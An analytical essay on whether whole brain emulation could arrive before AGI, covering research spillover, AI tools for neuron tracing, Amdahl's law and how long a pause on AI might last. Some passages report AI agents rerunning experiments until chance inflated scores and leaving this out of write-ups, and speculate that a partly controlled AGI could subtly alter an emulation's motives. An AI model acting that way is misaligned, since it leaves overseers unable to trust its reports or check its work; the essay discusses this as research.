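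Eth therefore looked for a technology that emulation needs and brain-inspired AI can do without, and settled on nanoscale neural probes, which would record what happens inside synapses throughout a living brain. Eth accepted that the probes would also speed up brain-inspired AI relative to engineered AGI, but still expected them to favour emulation overall. Emulation and brain-inspired AI have so much in common that they would probably arrive close together, while engineered AGI might arrive long before or long after them. An advantage of a few years is thus more likely to change which of the two brain-based technologies comes first than to change whether brain-inspired AI arrives before engineered AGI.

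That reasoning matters only if engineered AGI doesn't arrive first. It now seems likely to, in which case the probes would affect only whether emulation or brain-inspired AI comes second. Nobody has built such probes, but if they existed, biologists could watch synapses change while an animal learned. A designer of brain-inspired AI would want to see that at least as much as an emulation team would.

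Whole-brain scanning equipment looks like a better candidate today. Emulation needs a map of the entire brain, but someone looking for general principles can learn a lot from a cubic millimetre of cortex, which scientists have already mapped.

### How much spillover a programme can afford

Suppose AGI of any kind would arrive G years before emulation. A programme then brings emulation forward by a years and, through its by-products, AGI by b years. The new gap is:

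G − (a − b)

The gap narrows only if a is greater than b. Emulation comes first only if a − b is greater than G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is due in 2046 and emulation in 2060. If a programme brought emulation forward by ten years and AGI by three, emulation would arrive in 2050 and AGI in 2043. The gap would shrink from 14 years to seven, but AGI would still come first. With the same three-year spillover to AGI, the programme would have to bring emulation forward by more than 17 years to change the order.

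Narrowing the gap still has some value, because AGI might arrive later than expected. The long timeline used earlier assumes that the chance that AGI is still absent halves every 20 years. On that timeline, emulation at the end of 2060 would have a 31% chance of coming first. The programme would raise this to 44% if it had no effect on AI, but only to 39% if it also brought AGI forward by three years. Spillover would remove about a third of the benefit. With spillover, AGI would still come first in the other 61% of cases, and people would have three fewer years to prepare for it.

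It's easy to overestimate how much emulation research would hasten AGI. If brain-inspired AGI were 20 years behind engineered AGI, speeding it up by five years would not make AGI arrive any sooner. Emulation research hastens AGI only if it supplies something the leading AI systems lack, or if progress on those systems stalls.

### Partial emulations and who could use them

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay apparently by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives reasons to expect a large b. Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful to humanity but objects to what a project would have to produce before achieving one.

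Some parts of a brain are much easier to model than others, so a project will be able to reproduce some of the brain's abilities long before it can reproduce all of them. Benson-Tilsen calls these intermediate results partial brain emulations. The term covers even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, as well as the methods and tools for making one.

An AI developer could use a partial emulation even if it were nothing like a person. If a project emulated a mouse, for example, someone else could take the model of its cortex, make it many times larger and train it with ordinary machine learning. The result wouldn't have to think like a mouse to be useful. And if the emulation team had used machine learning to fill the gaps in its own brain model, it would have shown others how to train one this way.

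Benson-Tilsen has another argument that doesn't depend on these details. The usual plan assumes that emulations will be able to do something important that AI can't. If so, the project will have put that ability into a computer some time before it has a complete human emulation, and other people could then take it.

This argument is weaker if people want emulations for their motives rather than their abilities. Developers might accept emulations no cleverer than the AI available at the time, provided people could trust them. But even those emulations would need to keep learning for months, as people do, and AI companies very much want models that can do that.

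Benson-Tilsen also considers ways around the problem. A team could settle for a fixed-synapse model and avoid studying how neurons learn, but the copy would be about as valuable as a chatbot. Or a team could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but nearly every proposal for making emulation affordable involves understanding the brain well enough to leave something out. A team with the tools to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex.

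Keeping everything secret until the emulation worked would solve the problem in principle, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that any project could keep its secrets for the many years required. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and merely hearing that a method works helps others to find it. Scanning a human brain in one year could require thousands of workers, but most of them would not need to know the rules by which neurons learn, so a small team might keep those rules secret for a while. That team could not publish its work or get outside criticism, which is a serious handicap on such a hard problem.

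Readers of the essay objected that running an emulated brain wouldn't reveal how it works. One pointed out that researchers can already inspect every activation in a large AI model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. But scaling up an emulated mouse brain doesn't require such a theory, because developers often train systems they don't understand.

A better objection is that a literal copy may be too inefficient to be useful. Another commenter said that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating the original machine's individual transistors. Anyone who wanted to use a brain's methods would first have to work out the logic behind them. The strength of this objection depends on how much detail a brain model needs. With the simplest simulated neurons, a mouse brain might run on about 20 GPUs, so computing costs alone would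 not stop an AI company from experimenting with one. But nobody knows whether neurons that simple could learn as a mouse does.

### A company looking for the brain's algorithm

At least one well-funded company already wants results of this kind. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish raised $500 million in June at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included GV, owned by Google's parent company. Neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded Flourish in 2025. Chowdhry, in *Flourish*, describes the company's goal as discovering the brain's "core algorithm" and using it to build far more efficient AI.

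Flourish plans to have its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. The laboratory will study, among other things, cortical columns, small structures that repeat across the cortex and may play a key part in processing information. SiliconANGLE reports that the company hopes for a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices.

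At its present rate, the emulation field would take 12 to 25 years to spend $500 million. This is good evidence that people will pay for an account of how the brain learns and that an emulation project's discoveries would be used, but it isn't evidence that the brain has a single core algorithm or that using it would improve on today's AI.

Flourish also makes b harder to estimate. If the company is going to find the algorithm anyway, an emulation programme that finds it at about the same time does little to speed up AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts a version of this point, saying that it might be worth racing to finish an emulation if Flourish or a similar group had already discovered the dangerous parts but hadn't yet turned them into a powerful AI.

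### An estimate of one day

djbinder gets a very small value for b. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written mostly by Claude, estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the donor's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience:

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The range is 0.2 to 4 days, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI is further off, $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then, but neuroscience also has longer to contribute, and the two effects cancel out.

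The 3% is a judgement based mainly on the history of deep learning. On a generous count, neuroscience accounts for about 20% of the major advances over the whole period, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the last five. Some of the famous examples are doubtful. Richard Sutton, for example, developed temporal-difference learning, a way of learning from predictions of reward, nearly a decade before a 1997 study of dopamine suggested that brains do something similar.

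The donor's 7% share is based on the assumption that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on relevant neuroscience. Elsewhere, the memo puts spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion. With that figure, the donor's share would be 20%, and AGI would arrive about 2.2 days sooner.

On djbinder's figures, the same $100 million would also shorten the wait between AGI and emulation, but only by about nine days. For a $20 billion crash programme, simple multiplication gives a b of about five months, or a little over two years at the top of the range. That would be a modest drawback if the programme brought emulation forward by a decade.

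The estimate's main weakness is that it treats emulation research as average neuroscience. A successful emulation project would be far from average, and an average of 0.8 days could also mean a 1-in-2,300 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years. Benson-Tilsen explains the poor record by arguing that neuroscientists haven't yet learned much that AI researchers could use. If that's right, a and b will tend to rise together, because a programme that gets nowhere will hardly affect AI, while one that comes close to copying a human could affect it a great deal.

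### Innate drives and learning rules

Byrnes argued in 2023 that a wiring map would reveal more about the brain's innate drives, such as hunger and sociability, than about how it learns. On his theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for those drives, while the cortex and a few other large regions run general learning algorithms. A map of the cortex would mostly show the results of learning, like the weights of a trained AI model without the program that trained it. Biologists have also written tens of thousands of papers on the cortex, so he expects a bigger map to add little about how it learns.

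The circuits for innate drives are much less uniform. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, evidently Byrnes, describes a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, and says researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Maps would show biologists which groups to study first. Understanding these circuits should do little to bring AGI forward, since developers can build a powerful learning system without knowing how human compassion works. Marblestone and Payne's proposal to map five mammals, which the commenter had some part in creating, rests on the same idea.

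One objection is that maps made for emulation would also have to label receptors and other molecules, and these labels might reveal more about learning than the wiring does. The commenter answers that small laboratories have probably already measured such things on small pieces of cortex. Benson-Tilsen is not so sure, and suspects that publishing a mouse connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

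They both expect projects that aim at a true human emulation to produce dangerous AI capabilities on the way. So Byrnes's argument is a good defence of mapping, but not of a complete emulation programme, which also has to discover how synapses change with experience. That is probably the discovery AI developers would value most.

A programme could try to limit the damage by building its microscopes and tracing software first, then finding the rules and finishing the emulation before anyone else had time to use them. But the human scan has to wait for the rules. On the hopeful schedule for a crash programme, with a one-year scan, the first human emulation would be ready six years after researchers found the rules. AI developers would have a six-year head start if the rules leaked immediately, and still three years if nobody took them seriously until the mouse emulation worked.

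Byrnes thinks emulation might take longer still, even with a complete human connectome. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might be quite different from how neurons run them, in which case the team would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. An adult brain might also cope badly with a virtual body, because it has spent decades adapting to its own. Someone building a brain-inspired AI wouldn't have to preserve a particular person or translate their memories.

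## Using AI tools to speed up emulation before AGI arrives

AI already helps emulation researchers, though their work may also help AI developers. If AI tools could do decades of neuroscience in a few years, emulation might catch up with AGI without a vast budget. So far the tools work best on tasks where a computer can score the result, such as tracing neurons or predicting recorded activity. They can't speed up processes in tissue or living cells, and they are still poor at deciding which experiment to run next.

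### Tracing neurons

Tracing has gained the most from AI. With Google's PATHFINDER, a mouse connectome needs far less proofreading than planners assumed in 2023. But Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026 that verifying and annotating a fly's neurons still takes years of human effort. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 100 person-years for proofreading a large reconstruction by hand. Their software saved four person-years by attaching loose fragments, which would be 4% to 8% of that total.

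General-purpose AI models are not much use for proofreading brain maps until they are trained for it. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested several on proofreading tasks from mouse and fly maps, and the best still lagged behind experts. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on raw electron microscope images. The models had to judge whether the tracing software had wrongly split or merged a neuron, both at places where proofreaders had corrected a map and at similar places that needed no correction.

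On mouse and fly tissue, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57% and 73% without examples and between 62% and 76% with four, compared with 50% for guessing. Three much smaller models did far better after Li and colleagues trained them on hundreds of thousands of past decisions, scoring 94% to 95% on splits and 90% to 91% on merges across four species. A specialised vision network scored about the same, and small networks of this kind cost less to run.

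A 9% error rate is still high for this job. The female fly map took about three million corrections, and getting 9% of those wrong would leave 270,000 mistakes. The test was also easier than real proofreading, because Li and colleagues showed the models where to look. The best model trained only on mouse and fly tissue scored 77% on merge errors in human tissue, ten points above the best specialised network. A human project would therefore probably still need people to correct some reconstructions of human tissue first, to train the software.

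Mapping a human connectome still depends on better software. But once software can do all the checking, improving it further won't produce the map any sooner, because microscope speed will limit progress.

### Predicting activity and writing code

AI can already write programs that predict brain activity better than those human researchers had written. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that writes a program, runs it and uses its score to decide which version to develop further. On ZAPBench, the zebrafish benchmark, its best program beat all the earlier models except at predicting a single step ahead. The team then ran a second search for a program to make that prediction.

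This program predicts activity from earlier activity, without using the fish's wiring, so it is a simulation at best. To prepare for the fish's connectome, the same team also asked the system to write programs with Jaxley, a software library for detailed neuron models. They describe this as a first exploratory step.

Ordinary programming is unlikely to delay emulation. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and that most people its author meets at the leading AI laboratories now code entirely through AI. Emulation research, a field of fewer than 500 people, could benefit from that help. But the summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a lack of experimental data, rather than algorithms or hardware, as the main barrier to better models.

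AI would help most by predicting how neurons behave from their structure, because recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will probably remain infeasible. A neural network could learn to do this from the few animals in which researchers have measured both structure and activity, though Zanichelli and colleagues say the problem is still unsolved. Schons considers the approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored, and suggests studies costing tens of millions of dollars to find out what data it would need.

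In an encouraging result from 2026, a team led from Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish and used the map and other information to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The model covers only one circuit, but it includes learning, which whole-brain models mostly leave out.

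### Robots, microscopes and slow chemistry

Robots let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before. According to the appendix of djbinder's 2026 memo, an automated incubator with a liquid-handling robot costs $1 million to $5 million and can maintain 38,000 small wells of neurons at a time. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, so the system can handle about 200,000 wells a year.

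Preparing brain tissue for imaging involves long waits. In expansion microscopy, a gel needs about 12 hours to set around each small block of tissue, and a second gel needs another 12. Loosening the proteins takes about four hours, and so does each round of antibody staining. For a whole human brain, djbinder estimates that the chemistry would take at least several weeks, regardless of how many robots were used.

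AI could help engineers design faster microscopes and plan their manufacture. It would not produce the lenses, lasers and cameras, and djbinder expects the supply of these components to limit production more than assembly does.

A smarter AI might find a way to scan a brain without slicing it, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives reasons to doubt this. The scan would have to capture features about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. In a living brain, MRI resolves details of about 100,000 nanometres, and the best light microscopes resolve about 1,000 nanometres but reach only about a millimetre deep. Another approach tags neurons with DNA barcodes and reads their connections with a sequencing machine. It would require viruses to infect all 86 billion neurons of a living person, and it loses most of the information about where each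 synapse is and what it contains. The author admits not having thought very hard about what a superintelligence might invent, so these reasons don't prove that such a scan is impossible.

Molecular simulation is the step where AI has the best chance of replacing slow biological experiments, because a clever AI could improve the simulation algorithm itself. If a few quantities are enough to summarise what a synapse is doing, a program that tracked only those quantities instead of every molecule might need a thousandth of the computation. Researchers would still need to check the results against at least one batch of real neurons.

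### Why the gains don't multiply

The stages of the programme follow one another, so their times add up and the speedups from AI don't multiply. Suppose three stages take five years each, for a total of 15 years. If AI makes all three ten times faster, they take a year and a half, which is a tenfold gain, not a thousandfold one. If AI makes only the first one ten times faster, the total is still ten and a half years.

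This is one reason Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply. People also learn much of the skill over years of lab work and rarely write it down. And new discoveries can make the job longer. For example, researchers might find that a good model needs hundreds of kinds of molecular label instead of a few.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the time that remains when only part of a job gets faster. If a job takes T years, and a share p of it runs s times faster, the new time is:

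T × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an emulation programme would take 20 years and AI makes 60% of it ten times faster. The other 40% still takes 8 years, and the faster part takes 1.2, so 9.2 years remain. Other assumptions give these results:

| Share that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.7 years | 12.8 years | 12.1 years | 12 years |
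| 60% | 12 years | 9.2 years | 8.1 years | 8 years |
| 80% | 9.3 years | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 8 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |

If a programme takes 9.2 years with AI tools making 60% of the work ten times faster, making those same tasks a hundred times faster would save only another 1.1 years. Extending the tenfold speedup to 80% of the work would save 3.6 years. Better tracing software would therefore do little for a programme that already has good tracing software. A tool that helped with a neglected step, such as choosing molecular labels, could do much more.

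The same tools also speed up AI development, where a larger share of the work happens on computers. Suppose AGI would otherwise take 10 years, and the tools make 80% of the work on it ten times faster. AGI would then arrive in 2.8 years and emulation in 9.2, so the gap would shrink from ten years to 6.4, but AGI would still come first. Since emulation starts twice as far away in this example, to arrive first it would need more than twice the speedup that AI development gets.

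### Choosing the next experiment

AI can't shorten a two-month test on a mouse, but it could reduce the number of tests. Cutting the rounds from thirty to fifteen would save two and a half years. Good scientific judgement might therefore speed up emulation more than robotics could.

Some of this judgement doesn't need a very capable AI. If a team suspects that one of ten receptors explains a fault in its model, fairly simple software can work out which measurement would best tell them apart. The software can't help if the cause is an eleventh receptor that nobody listed. Then somebody has to notice that all the existing explanations are wrong and think of a new one.

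*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the original researchers rejected both papers that agents wrote in the study. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. Their papers got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were good and closely resembled the ones in the original papers. But they rejected those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised the drafts through dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the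 projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

Such faults would be hard to correct in an emulation project. An agent that dismissed a receptor after a weak test could leave it off the list of labels for a human scan. The scan destroys the brain, so that brain could not be scanned again with the missing label. An AI researcher who makes a similar mistake can often rerun the experiment the next day.

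*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a further problem in Epoch AI's experiment on inventing a training method. When the models stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, even though their notes indicated that this would inflate the results. One write-up barely mentioned the reruns and the other left them out, so the researchers had to check everything. AI doesn't speed up this human checking, so by Amdahl's law it limits the overall speedup, just as chemistry does.

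AI companies describe their own experience more favourably. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did much of the other AI's later training from a rather vague instruction. It also reports that Anthropic says humans make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in work that Claude can handle. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said its model had saved researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this contribution.

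These accounts can all be true. Training a smaller model is a familiar job with clear measures of success, which the two unpublished questions lacked. Emulation includes both kinds of work. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field lacks standard ways to judge a model, and creating them might be one of the cheapest ways to get more out of AI. The zebrafish benchmark shows how well this can work, since an AI could start improving its programs as soon as it had a score to aim for.

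Both experiments are small and tested AI research instead of neuroscience. The reviewers in the first also knew that an AI had written the papers. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and AI companies have released stronger models since. But in Epoch's experiment, even the newer models that had probably seen the human method failed to match it.

### What would remain for an AGI to do

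djbinder's schedule for a world that already has AGI gives an idea of how far thinking alone could shorten the work. With AI tracing the neurons and designing every experiment, the remaining months go on the following:

| Step | What fills the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons change | Two batches of cultured neurons, one to find the rules and one to check them, if simulations replace most experiments | 3–6 |
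| The same, if simulations aren't good enough | Three or four batches | 6–12 |
| Test the rules in a mouse | Scanning at least one mouse brain, running the emulation, comparing its behaviour, and probably repeating some of this | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | Preparing the tissue, imaging it and reconstructing the wiring | 2–4 |

The steps have to happen in this order, and their shortest times add up to seven months. In the best case, djbinder estimates roughly six months if everything works the first time, but thinks more than a year is more realistic.

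The schedule may still be too short, because it ends with the scan, before anyone has tested the human emulation. At five times human speed, six months of experience would take about five weeks to run, so testing need not add much time if the emulation works, but correcting a fault could take far longer. The mouse test is more worrying because two to four months, including the scan, leaves little time to notice a fault in learning that shows up only after a long period of ordinary life.

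Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than 20 years away. If an AGI could do the same work in 7 to 20 months, then over 90% of those 20 years must be spent on things other than unavoidable chemistry, such as raising money, training people, choosing experiments and recovering from mistakes. Schons and djbinder don't necessarily disagree, because Schons is describing what AI like today's could do for the field. The important question for whether emulation could arrive first is how much of that 90% AI short of AGI could remove.

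### Would the tools already be AGI?

AI tools may become strong enough to speed up emulation substantially only when AGI is too close for emulation to come first. If djbinder is right that finding the rules by which neurons change requires AI close to AGI, the tools would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI, but AGI would still come first.

For emulation to arrive first, AI would have to stay below AGI from when the tools appear until the programme finishes. Using the same illustrative figures, suppose 15 years of work remain when the tools appear. If they make 60% of that work ten times faster, the programme needs another 6.9 years. If they make 80% ten times faster, it needs 4.2 years, and if they make 90% a hundred times faster, it needs 1.6. Stronger tools would shorten this period, but they are also likely to appear closer to AGI.

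One reply is that emulation may not need general tools. A network that traces neurons can't do AI research, and Li and colleagues found that a small specialised network traces neurons about as well as a general model. A program that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its shape and receptors could be equally narrow, and so could a faster simulator of synapses. With enough good data, a set of such programs might remove much of the work without bringing AGI closer.

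This reply works for most of the tasks that AI already does well. It works less well for finding out why a mouse emulation has gone wrong, which may take the general judgement that the agents lacked in the Kirgis experiment. An AI with this judgement would be at least as useful for AI research, where it could test an idea in hours instead of months, and developers would very probably use it there first.

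The most plausible way to speed up emulation before AGI seems to be for scientists to supply the judgement that narrow AI tools lack and leave the rest of the work to the tools. Progress would then depend on a few hundred scientists and how fast they can learn from slow experiments. This approach might bring an optimistic arrival date in the late 2040s forward by some years. Achieving emulation by the early 2030s would also take a great deal of luck, because even a well-funded programme needs several years of experiments that must happen in sequence.

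Salamon mentioned another option in 2011, in which a partly controlled AGI comes first and produces the emulations. They would then help to build a more sophisticated AGI. Emulation would only have to arrive before AGI that people can't control. This fits djbinder's schedule fairly well, as the AGI would need to stay under control for about a year during the laboratory work.

The plan makes most sense if an emulation is easier to check than a plan for safe AI. In some respects it is, since people could compare the emulation's activity with recordings from the original brain, or see whether it reacts to drugs as a person does. But a small change to someone's motives might pass these tests, and an AGI that is only partly under control could have reasons to make one. Much weaker systems, with much less at stake, already produced misleading write-ups in Epoch's experiment.

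It is also unclear why the owners of such an AGI would wait. By djbinder's reasoning, the AGI would be cheaper to run than any emulation and easier to improve, so each month spent on emulation would give rivals time to catch up. A laboratory with a lead of several years could wait, but one with a lead of a few months could do so only if the law held its rivals to the same level.

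## Emulation as the goal of a pause on frontier AI

A law that capped every developer's AI at the same level of capability would give researchers the time they lack to develop emulation first. Governments would halt work on more capable AI, researchers would build human emulations during the halt, and the emulations would then help decide what happened next, or do the work themselves.

### How emulations would end the pause

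In 2024 MIRI hoped for a worldwide halt long enough to develop enhanced humans, uploads or something else. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative forum post, goes into more detail about what the uploads would do. The post, whose author admits to having no expertise, proposes creating them without scanning brains. Researchers would simulate the chemistry of proteins and train faster models to imitate the results. They would use those models to build models of organelles, the working parts of a cell, and then of whole cells. Finally they would simulate a nervous system growing from an embryo. The post argues that simulating development might not be much harder than simulating an adult brain, because a useful emulation has to simulate learning and other changes in adulthood anyway.

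That seems very optimistic, given how much computing it takes to simulate a single dendritic spine and that a growing brain has billions of cells that develop for years. The hope is that AI can find shortcuts, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did for predicting protein shapes. The method would also produce a new person instead of a copy of somebody already known to be trustworthy. At five times human speed, raising that person to age 20 would take four years.

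The author expects the project to work only if efforts to build superintelligence stop "for a long time". A short pause might be enough if human-level AGI did the engineering, but the author thinks this is unlikely.

At first the simulated people would work on AI safety as ordinary researchers, without modifying themselves. Later they would make one volunteer slightly smarter while the others monitored her, if possible with a reliable lie detector. By repeating this carefully, the group would eventually produce a superintelligence that had begun as a human. djbinder, whose 2026 memo also considers this route, doubts that it would be safer than starting with an engineered AI. Small chemical changes alter people's personalities, and making someone much smarter is a far bigger change.

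Emulations could also have a more modest role. They might work out how to make engineered AI safe and then advise governments to lift the pause. Or researchers might study an emulation as a working example of human values, though djbinder thinks they could learn most of the same things from living people and existing AI models.

The pause could not end as soon as the first emulation worked, because the second transition Bostrom expects, to engineered AI, would still be ahead. If emulations need five years to prepare for that transition, the pause has to continue for five years after the first one works.

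### The pauses on offer in late 2026

Support for slowing AI grew quickly in 2026, but most of the people who run AI companies have discussed delays of months at most.

In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories want coordination because no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

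Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he outlined a law for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to develop more powerful AI first, and he believes that developers can build AI safely.

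Even this has had a mixed reception. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had itself delayed some training, while *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside the company.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, comes closest to what an emulation plan needs. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. The pause might end within a few years, because the agency could finish its rules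 long before anyone finished an emulation, so the emulation plan would depend on the permanent ban.

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027. The publication Transformer judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

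On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework might eventually support a pause, but agreeing to manage risks is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to stop development.

*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill, mentions two older proposals. A widely signed open letter called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

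| Proposal | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait between models | Perhaps 60–90 days at a time | The calendar |
| Open letter on systems beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | The calendar |
| Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI | No fixed length | A new agency's safety rules |
| Ban backed by Hinton and Bengio | No fixed length | Scientific consensus and public support |
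| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Permanent | A new law |

None of these conditions requires an emulation. The hopeful crash programme described earlier takes 10 to 11 years, and Schons's optimistic date is more than 20 years away. About forty consecutive 90-day waits would add up to ten years.

A pause could be much shorter if it began after AGI existed. By djbinder's estimate, AGI would need only 7 to 20 months to complete a human emulation. That is closer to the delays under discussion, but even seven months is more than twice as long as a 90-day wait.

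### How likely a pause is to last

Suppose a pause is equally likely to collapse at any time, at a rate of h per year. In a very short time dt, the chance of collapse is h × dt, so the probability S that the pause is still in force falls like this:

dS/dt = −hS

At the start S is 1, so the chance of lasting T years is:

S(T) = e^(−hT)

The pause lasts 1/h years on average. If h is 5% a year, the average is 20 years, but the chance of the pause lasting that long is only 37%, because a few very long pauses raise the average.

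| Collapse rate | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 11 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 98% | 80% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% a year | 95% | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| 10% a year | 90% | 33% | 14% | 2% |
| 20% a year | 82% | 11% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

For a pause to have an even chance of lasting 20 years, the rate at which it might end must be below about 3.5% a year. If the emulations then needed five years for their work, the pause would have to last 25 years, and at a 5% rate it would have a 29% chance of doing so.

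Nobody knows the rate at which a pause would fail, and using the average of the possible rates understates its chance of lasting. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20% a year, the pause has about a 34% chance of lasting 20 years, which is the average of 67% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher. Using the average rate of 11% would give only an 11% chance. The pause would have a 48% chance of surviving its first ten years. If it did, its rate would probably be the lower one, and it would have a 72% chance of surviving the next ten.

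The rate might also rise over time. As chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient training methods, more people could build a banned system in secret. If the rate started at 2% and rose by one percentage point a year, the pause would have a 50% chance of lasting ten years but only a 9% chance of lasting 20. This would matter most for a slow emulation programme, which would need a longer pause.

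A pause after AGI might be far more fragile, since anyone who broke it could gain an advantage immediately. At a collapse rate of 10% a month, it would have a 50% chance of lasting seven months and a 14% chance of lasting 20 months. So a plan that needs 20 months of restraint after AGI could be as risky as one that needs 20 years of restraint before AGI.

### What finishing sooner is worth

The formula behind djbinder's estimate of what an early donation achieves comes from the same model. Suppose emulations take T months with a donor's help and T + Δ months without it. The donor makes a difference only if the pause survives to month T and would have collapsed during the following Δ months. The probability of that is:

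V = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T+Δ)) = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

Since 1 − e^(−x) is never greater than x, V is at most hΔe^(−hT). This is small if h is tiny, because the pause would have lasted anyway, and also if h is large, because it would have failed long before. To find the worst case in between, differentiate with respect to h and set the result to zero:

Δe^(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0

The solution is h = 1/T, so the donor can add at most:

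V = Δ/(eT)

For a 12-month build and a saving of 0.3 months, this is the 0.9% given earlier, which djbinder lowers to 0.3% to allow for less than ideal timing. The full calculation is then:

0.3% × 10% × 10% × 1,000 basis points = 0.03 basis points

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The first 10% is the chance that copies of trusted people offer a safety benefit nobody could get more cheaply, and the second 10% is the chance that the world then agrees on a pause. The 1,000 basis points are the assumed cut in the risk of catastrophe. $100 million buys a cut of 0.03 basis points, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

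This figure is the product of five uncertain inputs, including the months saved and the allowance for timing. Doubling all five would make it 32 times higher, about 10 basis points per billion, and halving them all would reduce it to about 0.01.

The two inputs about the emulations themselves have the least evidence. Someone who gave emulations a 50% chance of being useful, and thought useful ones would cut the risk by 30 percentage points, would get 4.5 basis points per billion. The allowance for timing is easier to check, because each value corresponds to a particular chance that the pause collapses. A value of 0.3% fits a pause with about a 1.1% chance of collapsing each month, which would last about seven years on average. If the chance were only 5% a year, the value would fall to 0.12%.

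djbinder's assumption that AGI comes first is also important. If a pause began before AGI, a programme could save years instead of days. Suppose a $20 billion crash programme finished in 11 years instead of 20. At a collapse rate of 5% a year, the chance that the pause lasted long enough would rise from 37% to 58%. That gain of 21 percentage points is 70 times djbinder's 0.3%, but the programme costs 200 times as much. With the other inputs unchanged, the return would be about 0.1 basis points per billion, and it would be lower still if the programme ran late.

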